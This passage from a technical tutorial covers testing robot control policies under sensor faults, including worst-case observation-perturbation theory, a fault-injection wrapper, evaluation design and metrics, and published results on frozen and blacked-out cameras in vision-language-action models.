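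| 0.6 | 0.7 | 2d | −1.2b | 0.69σ |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.11d | −1.11b | 1.01σ |

A stronger reaction suppresses faults in the physics but passes more sensor noise into the state. It barely helps against a sensor bias b, because the state and the reading always differ by b, so driving the reading towards 0 leaves the state close to −b.

Control engineers know this as a constraint on every feedback loop. *ECE171A 4 Sensitivity*, a lecture slide deck, defines the sensitivity S, which scales the effect of disturbances on the machine, and the complementary sensitivity C, which scales the effect of measurement noise. Since S + C = 1, a designer cannot make both small. For a constant error in the example, C is 1.2 and S is −0.2. Under a bias, C is the factor that sets the state and S is the factor that sets the reading.

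The usual compromise in the slides works because disturbances tend to be slow and sensor noise fast, so the designer can make the loop react strongly to slow changes and weakly to fast ones. It fails when a sensor is biased or drifting, because that error is also slow and the loop reacts strongly to it.

### Faults that produce the same path

Some sensor faults and motor faults produce identical motion. A sensor bias of b adds −0.6b to every update, and so does a motor offset of −0.6b. A sensor frozen at c produces the same path as a motor stuck at −0.6c. If the sensor reports half the true error, the state moves as it would with a motor at half strength. The sensor readings may still differ within each pair. Under the bias, the reading settles at −0.2b, while under the equivalent motor offset it settles at −1.2b. Residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, can help distinguish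 the faults in such cases.

The two faults also differ in what a controller can do about them. When the motor sticks, no policy can change the push. When the only sensor freezes, the motor still responds to commands, and a controller with memory can infer the state from the commands it has sent, as with the frozen shoulder sensor. If its estimate of x is off by 0.001 when the sensor freezes, the error grows by 10 percent per step and reaches 0.117 after 50 steps. The linear policy has no memory, so it can't do this, and with the reading frozen at 0 it would let the state reach 11.7 over the same 50 steps.

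### The state-adversarial MDP

Few learned policies are linear, but part of the reasoning carries over. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of false states that the sensors might report when the true state is s. An imagined adversary ν picks one of them, the policy draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment moves on from the true s. The result, called a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), contains only observation faults. The paper leaves changes in mass or length to the robust MDP, an older framework in which the adversary chooses the transition probabilities.

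If the adversary is fixed, the false reading and the policy merge into a single new policy on the healthy machine. In the linear example, a bias b turns the policy −0.6x into −0.6x − 0.6b. The physics stays the same, so the ordinary equations for a policy's value (its expected return from a given state) still apply. The value under the worst adversary solves

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

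A program can solve this for a small problem by sweeping repeatedly through the states and choosing the most damaging false reading for each.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The policy that is best without an adversary earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 100. An adversary that can report any state as any other can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores the reading. Always taking the first action is worth 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, whatever the sensors report. No policy is best from every state, so an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy, at least among policies without memory.

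### What the bound guarantees

For larger problems, the same paper offers an upper limit on the lost value. It uses the total variation distance, written D, between the action probabilities that a policy gives for two readings. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so D is 0 if the policy behaves identically and 1 if the two sets of actions do not overlap. The theorem has the form

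largest loss of value in any state ≤ α × (largest D between a true state and an allowed false one)

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R, where R is the largest absolute reward in a single step. For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802R.

That constant is slightly too small. The proof starts from an earlier theorem on the difference between two policies and drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first of two terms. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects α to 2R/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000R for γ = 0.99.

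A two-state example shows why the correction is needed. In the good state, the right action gives a reward of R and keeps the system there, while the wrong action gives −R and moves it to a bad state, where the reward is −R forever. Suppose the policy always acts correctly on true readings, but at each step there is a 0.00001 probability that a false reading makes it choose the wrong action. At γ = 0.99 the loss is 0.1998R. This exceeds the original formula's upper bound of 0.1980R but falls just under the corrected bound of 0.2000R.

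The one percent difference hardly matters in practice, because the bound is loose for most policies. With rewards between −R and R, every value lies between −100R and 100R, so no fault can lower the value by more than 200R. The bound is tighter than that only if D is below 0.01, or in general below 1 − γ. At the discount factor of about 0.83 that Schoepp and colleagues used for the Fetch arm, the threshold rises to about 0.17. If rewards run only from 0 to R, the largest possible loss halves, and so does the threshold.

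A deterministic policy rarely meets the condition. For such a policy, D is 0 if the false reading leaves the action unchanged and 1 otherwise, so with continuous actions almost any error makes the bound useless. In the linear example, a bias of 0.001 gives D = 1, even though the state shifts by only 0.0012.

Adding random noise to the action smooths this out. If the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, D is roughly 0.4 times the shift in the action divided by 0.1. (Zhang, Chen and colleagues give 0.8 because their formula for this case omits the factor of one half in the definition of D.) To keep D below 0.01, the reading error must stay below about 0.004. Even with rewards capped so that the theorem applies, the theorem would give no useful guarantee for a bias of 0.1, which causes a steady error of 0.12 according to the direct calculation.

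Andam and colleagues loosen the condition by replacing the largest D over all states with the average D over the states that the healthy policy visits, while keeping the same threshold. A policy that is oversensitive only in rare situations can therefore still satisfy the condition.

The bound also has to hold for the worst possible errors, so it is pessimistic about ordinary noise, which rarely does as much damage. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured an average return of 3,168 for a standard policy. Random errors of up to 0.075 in each normalised entry of the observation vector lowered the return to 2,915, while errors of the same maximum size, chosen to do the most damage, lowered it to 734.

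### Why a frozen sensor falls outside

The theorem allows any set B(s), but tests usually use small ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let every entry of the normalised observation vector be wrong by up to 0.05 for a two-legged walker and 0.075 for Hopper. Six years later, Andam and colleagues used limits between 0.05 and 0.15. Normalising usually means dividing each entry by its standard deviation, so these errors are a small fraction of the entry's ordinary variation.

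A frozen sensor leaves most entries correct and makes one of them, or the few computed from it, wrong by as much as the true value moves away from the frozen reading. A joint that swings one standard deviation either side of its average can be two standard deviations away from a frozen reading, which is 40 times a budget of 0.05. In the linear example, the error of a sensor frozen at 0 starts at 0.1 and passes 0.15 on the fifth step. A robustness score from small-budget tests therefore does not cover a frozen sensor.

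The theory also assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. A sensor frozen at a wrong constant fits this assumption if B(s) contains that constant for every s. A sensor frozen at its last good value does not, because its reading depends on when it froze, and neither does drift, because it depends on time.

For a memoryless policy, we can avoid both problems by letting B(s) contain every state that differs from s only in the entries that the sensor feeds, then solving the worst-case equation for that set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP with the sign of the rewards reversed. Using history gives no advantage in an ordinary MDP, so the solution is a lower bound on the policy's value under any freeze, drift or dropout of that sensor. This lower bound may be far too low, because it allows the sensor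 to report the most damaging value at every step, which a stuck sensor cannot do. The simple bound does not help here, because D is often close to 1 when errors are this large.

### How much observation error a policy tolerates

Someone who has to approve a policy may need to know how wrong the sensors can become before performance drops too far, rather than the effect of a known fault. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* for problems with finitely many states, actions and readings.

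They start with a POMDP with a nominal observation function O, a fixed policy, and the largest loss of value that the user will accept. They look for the largest number δ such that the loss stays acceptable whenever no probability in O changes by more than δ. The policy must be a finite-state controller, a set of memory nodes in which each node has an action and each reading determines the next node. A larger δ only gives the adversary more options, so if some δ is too large, every larger one is too. The algorithm can therefore use a simple search that repeatedly halves the interval between a safe value and an unsafe one.

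The hard part is finding the worst observation function for a given δ. Kraske and colleagues split each time step in two. The machine first moves under its fixed physics, and then the sensor gives a reading, with probabilities the adversary can alter. This way the adversary can change only the sensor. Multiplying the transition and observation probabilities together would produce an ordinary Markov chain, but an adversary that altered the products could choose values that correspond to no valid observation function.

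The fault has two versions. In the "sticky" version, the altered probabilities depend only on the state and action, like those of a permanently miscalibrated instrument. In the "non-sticky" version, they may also depend on the history. The non-sticky version allows every fault the sticky one does and more, so its δ is never larger and is safe to use for both. It is also much faster to compute. On a benchmark with 6,273 states, the non-sticky algorithm took about six minutes, while the sticky one took almost three and a half hours. The non-sticky algorithm also handled 16,385 states in about half an hour.

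The tolerances vary widely between tasks. In Tiger, a person listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. In Baby, a carer decides from a baby's crying whether to feed it.

| Task | δ for a 5 percent loss | δ for a 25 percent loss | δ for an 85 percent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
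| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample (5 × 5 grid) | 0.141 | 0.706 | 1 |

For a 5 percent loss, the RockSample policy tolerates about 45 times as much change in its observation probabilities as the Tiger policy. A δ of 1 means no permitted change can cause the stated loss, and the worst loss for the RockSample policy was 34.8 percent. To check the method, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 extreme observation functions at random for each setting. None caused a larger loss than the algorithm had predicted, and the worst came very close to the prediction.

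Policies with similar nominal performance can differ in how much measurement error they tolerate. In a case study on factory inspection, one policy was designed for a machine with 99 percent accuracy and another for a machine with about 90 percent accuracy. Each accepted roughly 1 in 100 faulty parts on its own machine, but the second policy tolerated far more additional measurement error before the share of faulty parts it accepted reached a given limit.

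A second case study shows that the direction of an error can matter more than its size. A lunar-style rover chooses between a short corridor, which may contain impassable sand, and a longer safe route. If a 20 percent loss of value is acceptable, the policy tolerates a δ of 0.2. A rover that mistakes firm sand for impassable sand takes the longer route and still arrives, but one that mistakes impassable sand for firm sand gets stuck.

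In a smaller version of the rover problem, the sticky and non-sticky tolerances differ: for a 10 percent loss, they are 0.108 and 0.101 respectively. The rover measures the sand's grain size and then its texture, which together determine whether the sand is passable. The damaging texture error is "smooth" after one size reading and "angular" after the other. A fixed miscalibration cannot favour both errors for the same sand, but a history-dependent fault can.

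The results need careful reading for a stuck sensor, because freezing at a constant raises the probability of one reading to 1 in every state. In the usual version of Tiger, listening gives the correct side 85 percent of the time, so a sensor stuck on "left" changes a probability by 0.85 whenever the tiger is on the right. That is 18 times the change that is enough to cut the policy's value by 85 percent.

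A δ of 1 does not fully cover freezing either, because the method never introduces a reading that the nominal model rules out in a given state. Kraske and colleagues restrict it this way because designers typically define a controller's response only to readings it can expect. In the standard RockSample, the sensor is exact when the rover is on top of a rock, so the analysis keeps it exact there, whereas a sensor stuck on "good" would give the wrong reading on top of a bad rock. To cover a freeze, the user has to give every reading at least a small probability in every state of the nominal model and check that the controller has a response to each.

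## Injecting sensor faults in a simulator and scoring the result

Exact worst-case calculations need a small, finite model of the task. For a neural network that controls a seven-jointed arm, testers usually inject a fault in a simulator instead and compare the policy's score with its score in a run without the fault. The code is short. The main difficulties are putting the fault where a real one would occur and calculating the score from values the fault hasn't changed.

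### Where the fault enters

A simulated sensor fault should alter the raw reading, before software processes it for the policy. The software usually calculates derived quantities from the readings, such as gripper position and joint velocity, and assembles the observation vector. It then normalises each entry by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and it may stack several recent vectors together.

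When software calculates joint velocity from the change between successive angle readings, a test that alters only the angle entry of the observation leaves out the velocity errors that a sensor fault would cause. Suppose the shoulder is at 0.60 radians and the control step lasts 0.04 seconds. If the sensor freezes, the calculated velocity falls to zero even if the joint is moving. If the reading drops to 0, the calculated velocity is −15 radians per second for one step, then zero, then a spike of the opposite sign when the reading returns. Random errors of 0.01 radians in the angle become errors of about 0.35 radians per second in the velocity, because each difference contains two errors and is divided by 0.04.

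Altering a single observation entry is correct when the sensor feeds only that entry, or when the fault is in the message that carries it. Simulating a faulty joint sensor on the Fetch arm takes more work, because the arm's standard simulator does not calculate the gripper position from the joint angles. The tester has to add that calculation and feed it the faulty angle.

Injecting a fault after normalisation changes its size. Suppose the shoulder readings in training averaged 0.8 radians with a standard deviation of 0.2. A raw reading of 0 then reaches the network as −4, far outside the usual training range, while a zero inserted after normalisation represents the average reading of 0.8. A report might describe both tests as "dropped sensor". Noise of 0.1 in normalised units is 0.02 radians for this joint, and the tester has to make that conversion before comparing it with a sensor's data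 sheet.

Injecting a fault after the readings are stacked causes a different error. Suppose the policy receives the last four shoulder readings, and they are 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 when the sensor freezes. If the fault is injected before stacking, the stack fills with 0.38 over the next three steps and the joint appears to stop. If the tester freezes the finished stack, the policy receives the same four rising numbers at every later step, so the joint appears to keep moving while its position never changes, which a broken encoder would not produce. Noise added to the finished stack is also unrealistic, because it gives the same old reading a new error at every step, whereas a real reading keeps its error as it moves back through the stack.

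The fault must not enter the simulator's state, because writing 0.38 into the simulated shoulder joint moves the arm. This can happen by accident when a simulator returns a view of its memory instead of a copy, since editing the reading then also edits the joint. Replaying recorded actions, as described earlier, exposes the mistake. If a joint controller uses the same sensor, the tester also has to decide whether the fault reaches the controller, and report the choice.

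### A wrapper in pseudocode

A wrapper is a layer of code between the simulator and the policy. This one fails a single raw sensor, number `i`:

```
class FaultySensor:
    # settings: i, mode, onset, duration, value, sigma

    def reset(self, seed):
        self.env.reset(seed)
        self.fault_rng = new_generator(seed + 1000000)
        self.build.reset()        # clear velocity history and frame stack
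        self.t, self.held = 0, None
        return self.observe()

    def step(self, action):
        reward, ended = self.env.step(action)    # uses the true state
        self.t += 1
        return self.observe(), reward, ended

    def observe(self):
        y = copy(self.env.read_sensors())
        i = self.i
        noise = self.fault_rng.normal(0, 1)      # draw at every step
        faulty = self.onset <= self.t < self.onset + self.duration
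        if not faulty or self.held is None:
            self.held = y[i]                     # last good reading
        if faulty and self.mode == "frozen":
            y[i] = self.held if self.value is None else self.value
        if faulty and self.mode == "dropped":
            y[i] = 0.0
        if faulty and self.mode == "noisy":
            y[i] = y[i] + self.sigma * noise
        return self.build(y)      # derived entries, normalising, stacking
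```

The function `build` turns raw readings into the observation vector, using normalisation statistics fixed at the end of training. The wrapper draws one random number per step whether or not the fault is on, then scales it by `sigma`. Runs at different noise levels therefore have the same pattern of errors at different sizes, which makes the levels easier to compare.

### What to vary

The natural first choice for a frozen sensor's value is its last good reading, followed by constants at both ends of the sensor's range and one near its average. The fault can last from a single step to the rest of the episode. Noise levels should start at the sensor's specified accuracy and increase. A full grid of seven joint sensors, five frozen values, four onset times and four durations has 560 conditions, and running 100 episodes of 50 steps for each takes 2.8 million control steps. Varying one setting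 at a time around a base case and then trying random combinations takes fewer steps.

Onset needs the most thought, because a fixed step falls at a different stage of the task in each episode. If an arm has already reached its target by step 25, freezing its shoulder sensor then has little effect. One solution is to tie the onset to an event. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One camera failed at the first observation in some runs and after the gripper closed in others. To detect closing, the program waited until the gap between the fingers had stayed below 2 centimetres for three consecutive steps, then started the fault after a random delay of 0 to 10 steps. A frozen camera kept supplying the image from that moment while the simulated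 physics carried on. The trigger measures only the width of the gap, so it also fires when the gripper closes on nothing.

### What to hold fixed

Each faulty episode needs a fault-free counterpart with the same policy, starting state and random seeds. The two run identically until the fault begins, so the difference in their scores comes from the fault.

Pairing also saves computation. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, mostly because some starting positions are easier. The difference between two unpaired episodes then has a standard deviation of 14.1. If the returns of paired episodes have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.5, and the test needs a tenth as many episodes for the same precision. A severe fault weakens the correlation and reduces the saving.

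Suh and colleagues paired 150 episodes per condition, from ten tasks with 15 starting states each. Before comparing the episodes in each pair, they checked that the task labels, seeds and first recorded position of the target object matched. They then estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the data. Each resample drew ten tasks with replacement and kept all 15 pairs from each. Resampling single episodes would probably have made the intervals too narrow, since episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The intervals still describe only one trained copy of each policy. Retraining from another random seed could give a policy with a different weakness, and measuring that requires testing several trained copies.

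### A matched fault in the physics

A drop in return under a sensor fault is easier to interpret next to the drop under a dynamics fault, but the two faults must be comparably severe, and equal standard deviations do not ensure that. In the one-number loop from the previous section, noise of 0.1 on the sensor makes the state vary by about 0.07, while noise of 0.1 on the motor command makes it vary by about 0.12. The motor noise looks 1.7 times as harmful only because the policy multiplies each sensor error by 0.6 before it reaches the motor. Motor noise of 0.06 would produce motion statistically identical to that from sensor noise of 0.1. On HalfCheetah, sensor noise did more harm than motor noise of the same standard deviation.

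To compare a sensor fault with a dynamics fault of equal severity, a tester can train a reference policy with each fault on from the start. The return each reference loses relative to a healthy one shows how much harder the fault makes the task for a policy trained with it. Suppose random actions score 0, a healthy reference scores 100, and a reference trained with the frozen shoulder sensor scores 90. If references trained with elbow slips of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 radians score 99, 96 and 90, the 0.20 slip matches the frozen sensor. The tester then compares how much return the original policy loses under each of these two faults. This is more defensible than adjusting the dynamics fault until the original policy loses the same return under both, which is circular because it makes the two losses equal by construction.

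This takes at least one training run per fault level, and an undertrained reference policy makes a fault look worse than it is. A reference policy with memory comes closer to the smallest loss any policy could achieve. If the training runs are impractical, the tester can set each fault to the level expected in service, for example the noise of an old encoder and the slip of a worn gear. Comparing the results shows which fault matters more on that machine, but not which kind of fault the policy handles better at equal difficulty.

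### Scoring from the true state

The simulator should calculate the reward and the end of the episode from the true state. In the pseudocode, `env.step` does this before the wrapper alters anything. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in its problem definition. The policy may receive a false observation and a false reward, but its objective is the sum of the real rewards for the true state and the action the machine executed.

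Some training code later lets the sensor fault affect the score, for example by recalculating success from the gripper position in the wrapper's output. The true position should therefore go in a separate log that the policy never receives.

A policy that chooses random actions without using the observation can help check that an injected fault changes only the readings. Such a fault leaves the physics alone, so with the same seeds the policy's true path and score must be exactly the same with and without it. An untrained network responds to its input, but not in a useful way, so its average score should barely change. If either policy's score changes much, the fault has probably leaked into the physics, the reward or the rule that ends the episode.

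Suppose random actions leave the Fetch gripper 30 centimetres from its target on average, for a return of −15 over 50 steps. If the program calculates the reward from a position that is wrong by 17 centimetres, the reported return can shift by as much as 8.5 in either direction, even though the arm moves exactly as before.

The control can also fail to detect a leak. If the untrained policy never succeeds, its success rate stays at zero even when there is a leak, so return or distance is a better measure. An untrained walking robot may fall within a second, before a late fault begins, so the control's fault needs to start at the first step. A real dynamics fault may well change the untrained policy's score, and this does not indicate a mistake. It is also worth running the trained policy with the wrapper in place and the fault size set to zero, which should reproduce the healthy run exactly.

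### The immediate drop and the later recovery

A policy that keeps learning after the fault begins has two separate results, the damage at onset and what it regains afterwards. To measure the first, the tester switches learning off and evaluates the same fixed policy with and without the fault. For the second, Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score (SAS). It uses performance rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible level and 1 the best, and it needs these quantities:

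- B, the average performance in a window before the fault
- A, the average in a window of length H after it
- L, the lowest performance in the later window
- E, the performance at the end of that window
- T, the time from onset until performance reaches a chosen target after its lowest point

If performance never reaches the target, T equals H. If it never falls below B, or never falls below the target, T is 0. The score first moves the later average part of the way towards the earlier one:

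F = A + (B − A) × (1 − A)/(2 − A)

It then combines F with the final level and divides by a penalty for slow recovery:

SAS = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − (E − L)) × (1 − E)]

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of episodes. A sensor then freezes, and with learning off the policy succeeds in 10 percent, an immediate drop of 0.80. Learning resumes with a target success rate of 0.80, and the success rates over the next five blocks of training are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80. Then B = 0.90, A = 0.56, L = 0.20, E = 0.80, T = 4 blocks and H = 5 blocks. F is 0.664, the numerator is 0.729 and the denominator is 1.064, so the score is about 0.68.

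The score gives credit for performance before the fault, so a policy that loses more can score higher. If the policy had averaged only 0.56 before the fault and then followed exactly the same path, F would be 0.56 and the score would drop to 0.63, even though the policy would have lost less. SAS is therefore a poor measure of how much a fault reduces performance. Wibowo and colleagues advise reporting it together with its components and a run without the fault, and the components are the more useful part.

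The choice of recovery target also affects the result. In the grid-navigation experiment, the target was a success rate of 0.90, but PPO averaged only 0.73 before the shift, so it could return to its old level and still count as unrecovered.

Their measure of the immediate drop can also understate it. It subtracts the last value before the shift from the first value after it, and in that experiment each value was an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new episode could change it by at most 0.02. For DQN under the shifted view, the reported immediate change was −0.016, close to the largest possible fall, but the success rate after the shift averaged less than half its earlier level. Running a block of evaluation episodes before and after the onset, with learning off, avoids this problem.

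A policy that does not learn can appear to recover from a temporary fault, because performance rises when a frozen sensor starts working again. The adaptation score therefore makes sense only for a fault that lasts through the whole window.

### Physical safety beside task success

Suh and colleagues recorded physical events as well as task success, because two policies can fail a task equally often while one stops the arm in mid-air and the other drives it into a shelf. Their simulator calculated these events from the true motion 20 times a second.

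| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Unwanted contact | The robot touches an object other than the target or the arena |
| Disturbed object | Another object stays more than 2 cm from its starting place for six samples in a row |
| Sustained force | Contact force exceeds 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row |
| Excess joint speed | Any joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit |
| Joint near its limit | The second or seventh joint comes within 0.05 of its limit on a normalised scale |
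| Dropped object | The fingers lose a lifted object, which then falls more than 5 cm in 0.1 seconds |

These thresholds suit a table-top arm, and other machines need different ones. Sampling 20 times a second can miss a brief peak in force. A robot that stands still scores perfectly on almost all of these measures, so they mean little without the success rate.

The rates also depend on how long the tester watches and on whether the event could have happened in a given episode. For example, a robot cannot drop an object it never grasped. Under one camera condition, π0.5 dropped the object in 14 of 150 episodes (9.3 percent), but it grasped the object in only 125, so the rate among those was 11.2 percent. Suh and colleagues use all 150 episodes for their main comparison because the episodes that reach a grasp differ between conditions.

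The observation window can change a result even more. In a version of GR00T that received no readings of its own joints, the share of episodes with drops was 36 percentage points higher with a black wrist camera than with a frozen one over the whole episode, but 17 points higher in the first 50 steps after the fault began. In the matching version of π0.5, the frozen camera was 27 points worse than the black one on excess joint speed over the whole episode but no different in the first 50 steps, because a frozen image does its damage as it goes out of date. The test plan should set the window in advance, since a tester who picks it after seeing the results can choose the one that gives a preferred answer.

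### What two existing suites let a tester set

Two open-source packages provide some of the tools for this. The realworldrl-suite, from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, adds faults to simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. Robust Gymnasium, from Gu and colleagues, covers more than sixty tasks, including the Fetch arm. Its fault modules, called disruptors, act on observations, actions or the environment.

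| Setting | realworldrl-suite | Robust Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Gaussian, with a chosen standard deviation | Gaussian or uniform, with a chosen mean or range |
| Frozen sensor | Holds the last value for a set number of steps | No such mode described |
| Dropped sensor | Gives zero for a set number of steps | No such mode described |
| Timing of sensor faults | Random, through a failure probability | Any step or episode, at fixed or random intervals, in training or only in testing |
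| Delay | Whole steps, for observations, actions or rewards | Not among the listed modes |
| Action faults | Noise, dropped, stuck or repeated actions | Noise |
| Physics | Lengths, masses, damping, friction and similar, changed between episodes on a schedule | Gravity, wind and body dimensions, in some tasks |
| Deliberate attack | None | Any algorithm, including a language model, chooses the false reading |
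| Safety | Limits on joint angle, joint speed, foot force and others | Separate tasks with safety costs |

The realworldrl-suite applies stuck and dropped values to each entry of the observation vector independently. The tester sets the failure probability and the outage length, but not which entries fail or when. If an entry cannot fail again during an outage, a failure probability p and an outage of n steps leave it faulty for a fraction np/(1 − p + np) of the time. A probability of 0.01 with 50-step outages gives 34 percent, about the same as a probability of 0.3 with single-step outages. The simulated four-legged robot has 78 entries, so with either combination roughly 25 of them are wrong at any moment. At the harshest setting Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried, a probability of 0.7 with 50-step outages, each entry is faulty 99 percent of the time.

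Stuck and dropped actions take the same two settings as stuck and dropped observations, so they are convenient dynamics faults for comparison. Changes to lengths or friction take effect only between episodes, so they cannot match the timing of a sensor that fails halfway through one. When the tester enables the safety limits, the suite by default adds true-or-false entries to the observation vector, showing whether the robot is currently within each limit. If those entries come from the true joint angles, they give the policy information that the broken sensor should hide. A single setting removes them.

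In Robust Gymnasium, the test script passes the fault settings along with the action at every step, so a tester should be able to change them mid-episode. The noise range needs checking because a range that isn't centered on zero also adds a bias. In one comparison, Gu and colleagues drew uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, which combines a bias of 0.5 with noise whose standard deviation is about 0.17. The package lists physics changes for its standard walking and running robots but not for the Fetch tasks. In those tasks, a matched dynamics fault has to act on the commands or come from the tester's own code.

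Neither package can directly freeze a chosen raw sensor at a chosen value and step, so that test still needs a wrapper like the one above.

### Common mistakes and their symptoms

Most errors in a fault test show up in the logs if the tester records the true state, the sensor readings and the length of every episode.

| Mistake | How it shows in the numbers |
|---|---|
| The fault edits the simulator's state | The random-action policy takes a different path from the onset |
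| The reward comes from the faulty reading | The reported return is near its maximum while the true distance to the target stays large |
| A faulty reading ends the episode | Many episodes end at the onset step, and the reward per step before it is normal |
| The fault alters one of several entries that share a sensor | The loss is smaller than with a raw-sensor fault, and the log shows a constant angle with a changing velocity |
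| The zero for a dropped sensor enters after normalisation | Dropping the sensor costs less than freezing it at almost any other value |
| Normalisation statistics keep updating during the test | The loss tends to shrink from episode to episode although the policy is fixed |
| The fault freezes the whole frame stack | The logged stack never changes, yet its frames differ from one another |
| The fault and the physics share a random number generator | At noise level zero, single episodes differ from their healthy twins |
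| The noise has a non-zero mean | The average reading error settles at a constant instead of near zero |
| The fault begins after the task is over | Many faulty episodes match their healthy twins exactly |

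## What published tests have measured

Published tests of faulty sensors differ most in whether the policy was trained with the fault. If the policy trained on healthy sensors and the fault begins only in testing, the drop in score measures how much the fault harms a fixed policy. If the fault was present throughout training, the score measures how well a policy can learn to work with that sensor, and it is usually higher. Some well-known sweeps report scores from agents trained with the fault, so using those scores to estimate the harm to a fixed policy underestimates it.

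### Black and frozen cameras

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh et al., September 2026). The researchers fine-tuned two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, on recorded demonstrations rather than training them by reinforcement learning. The cameras worked during fine-tuning and failed only in testing, except in a trial of training with blackouts, which a later section on remedies covers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might recover better from the same fault, because it has usually reached many bad positions in training and learned to leave them, while demonstrations contain few such positions.

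In the simulated tests, a robot arm moved objects on a tabletop. Each policy received one image from a scene camera facing the tabletop, one from a camera on the wrist, and proprioception (readings of the hand's position and orientation and of the two fingers). One camera went black or froze while everything else worked normally. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the fault began at the first observation. Each figure is based on 450 episodes.

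| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Scene camera black | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Freezing either camera was worse than blacking it out, for both policies. The difference was larger in physical damage than in success. The next table covers π0.5 on one group of tasks, with 150 episodes per condition. The policy succeeded in 21.3 percent of episodes with a black wrist camera and in none with a frozen one.

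| Measure for π0.5 | No fault | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Share of steps touching objects other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes with sustained force above 100 newtons | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes with a joint above its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The arm did more damage with the frozen camera than with the black one because it went to the wrong places. It did not push harder, as its average movement command was 0.65 with the frozen camera and 0.67 with the black one, in the policy's own units. Episode length explains little of the difference. Failed episodes run longer, which leaves more time for an accident, but nearly four in five of the blackout episodes also failed.

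A frozen camera sends the arm off course gradually. Suh and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each movement command and the command at the same step of a matching fault-free episode. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. With the wrist camera frozen, the median cosine was 0.99 or higher over the first 20 steps, which is one second of motion. Between steps 50 and 79, it had fallen to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, so the commands' directions had almost no relation to the fault-free ones. With the wrist camera black, the medians for those later steps were still 0.74 and 0.76.

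The later cosines somewhat overstate the error in the commands themselves. Once the two arms are in different places, the fault-free command is no longer right for the faulty arm, so some of the later difference comes from earlier mistakes. The timing still matters for test design, because a test that stops a second after a camera freezes would show almost no error.

Blackout affected the gripper more than the direction of movement. In fault-free episodes the gripper closed around the object and stayed closed until the task was done, but under blackout both policies switched more often between opening and closing. When the policy had no proprioception, a black wrist camera often made the gripper close at the start of the episode.

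The wrist camera matters so much because it shows the object close up. In a further experiment, the simulator left the objects out of one camera's image while they stayed physically on the table. With the objects missing from the scene camera's image, π0.5 still succeeded in 42.0 percent of episodes and GR00T in 82.7 percent. With the objects missing from the wrist camera's image, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7 percent of episodes and GR00T in none, although the scene camera still showed the objects.

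Proprioception seems to help more when the scene camera goes black than when it freezes. In the same group of tasks, removing proprioception lowered π0.5's success rate by 10.6 percentage points and GR00T's by 12.0 with a black camera, compared with 1.4 and 6.6 points with a frozen one. But with the camera frozen, the two policies succeeded in only 2.7 and 7.3 percent of episodes even with proprioception, so their success rates had little room to fall. The smaller drops don't show that a frozen picture makes the other readings useless.

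The team also ran π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition and the fault present from the start. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with the scene camera black, five with the scene camera frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. The order matches the simulation, but nine against five is weak evidence that freezing the scene camera does more harm than blacking it out. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. In two of the nine successful blackout trials, the arm also touched something it should not have, which the success rate does not include. In simulation, a frozen camera tended to drive joints towards their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

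### Noise in the readings and noise in the commands

Tests that set a sensor fault beside a fault in the physics are rarer. The HalfCheetah results mentioned earlier come from one, which Gu and colleagues ran on a PPO policy for their Robust Gymnasium paper. They added the noise only in testing, at two levels, and Wibowo and colleagues give these returns:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise on observations | Noise on commands |
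|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

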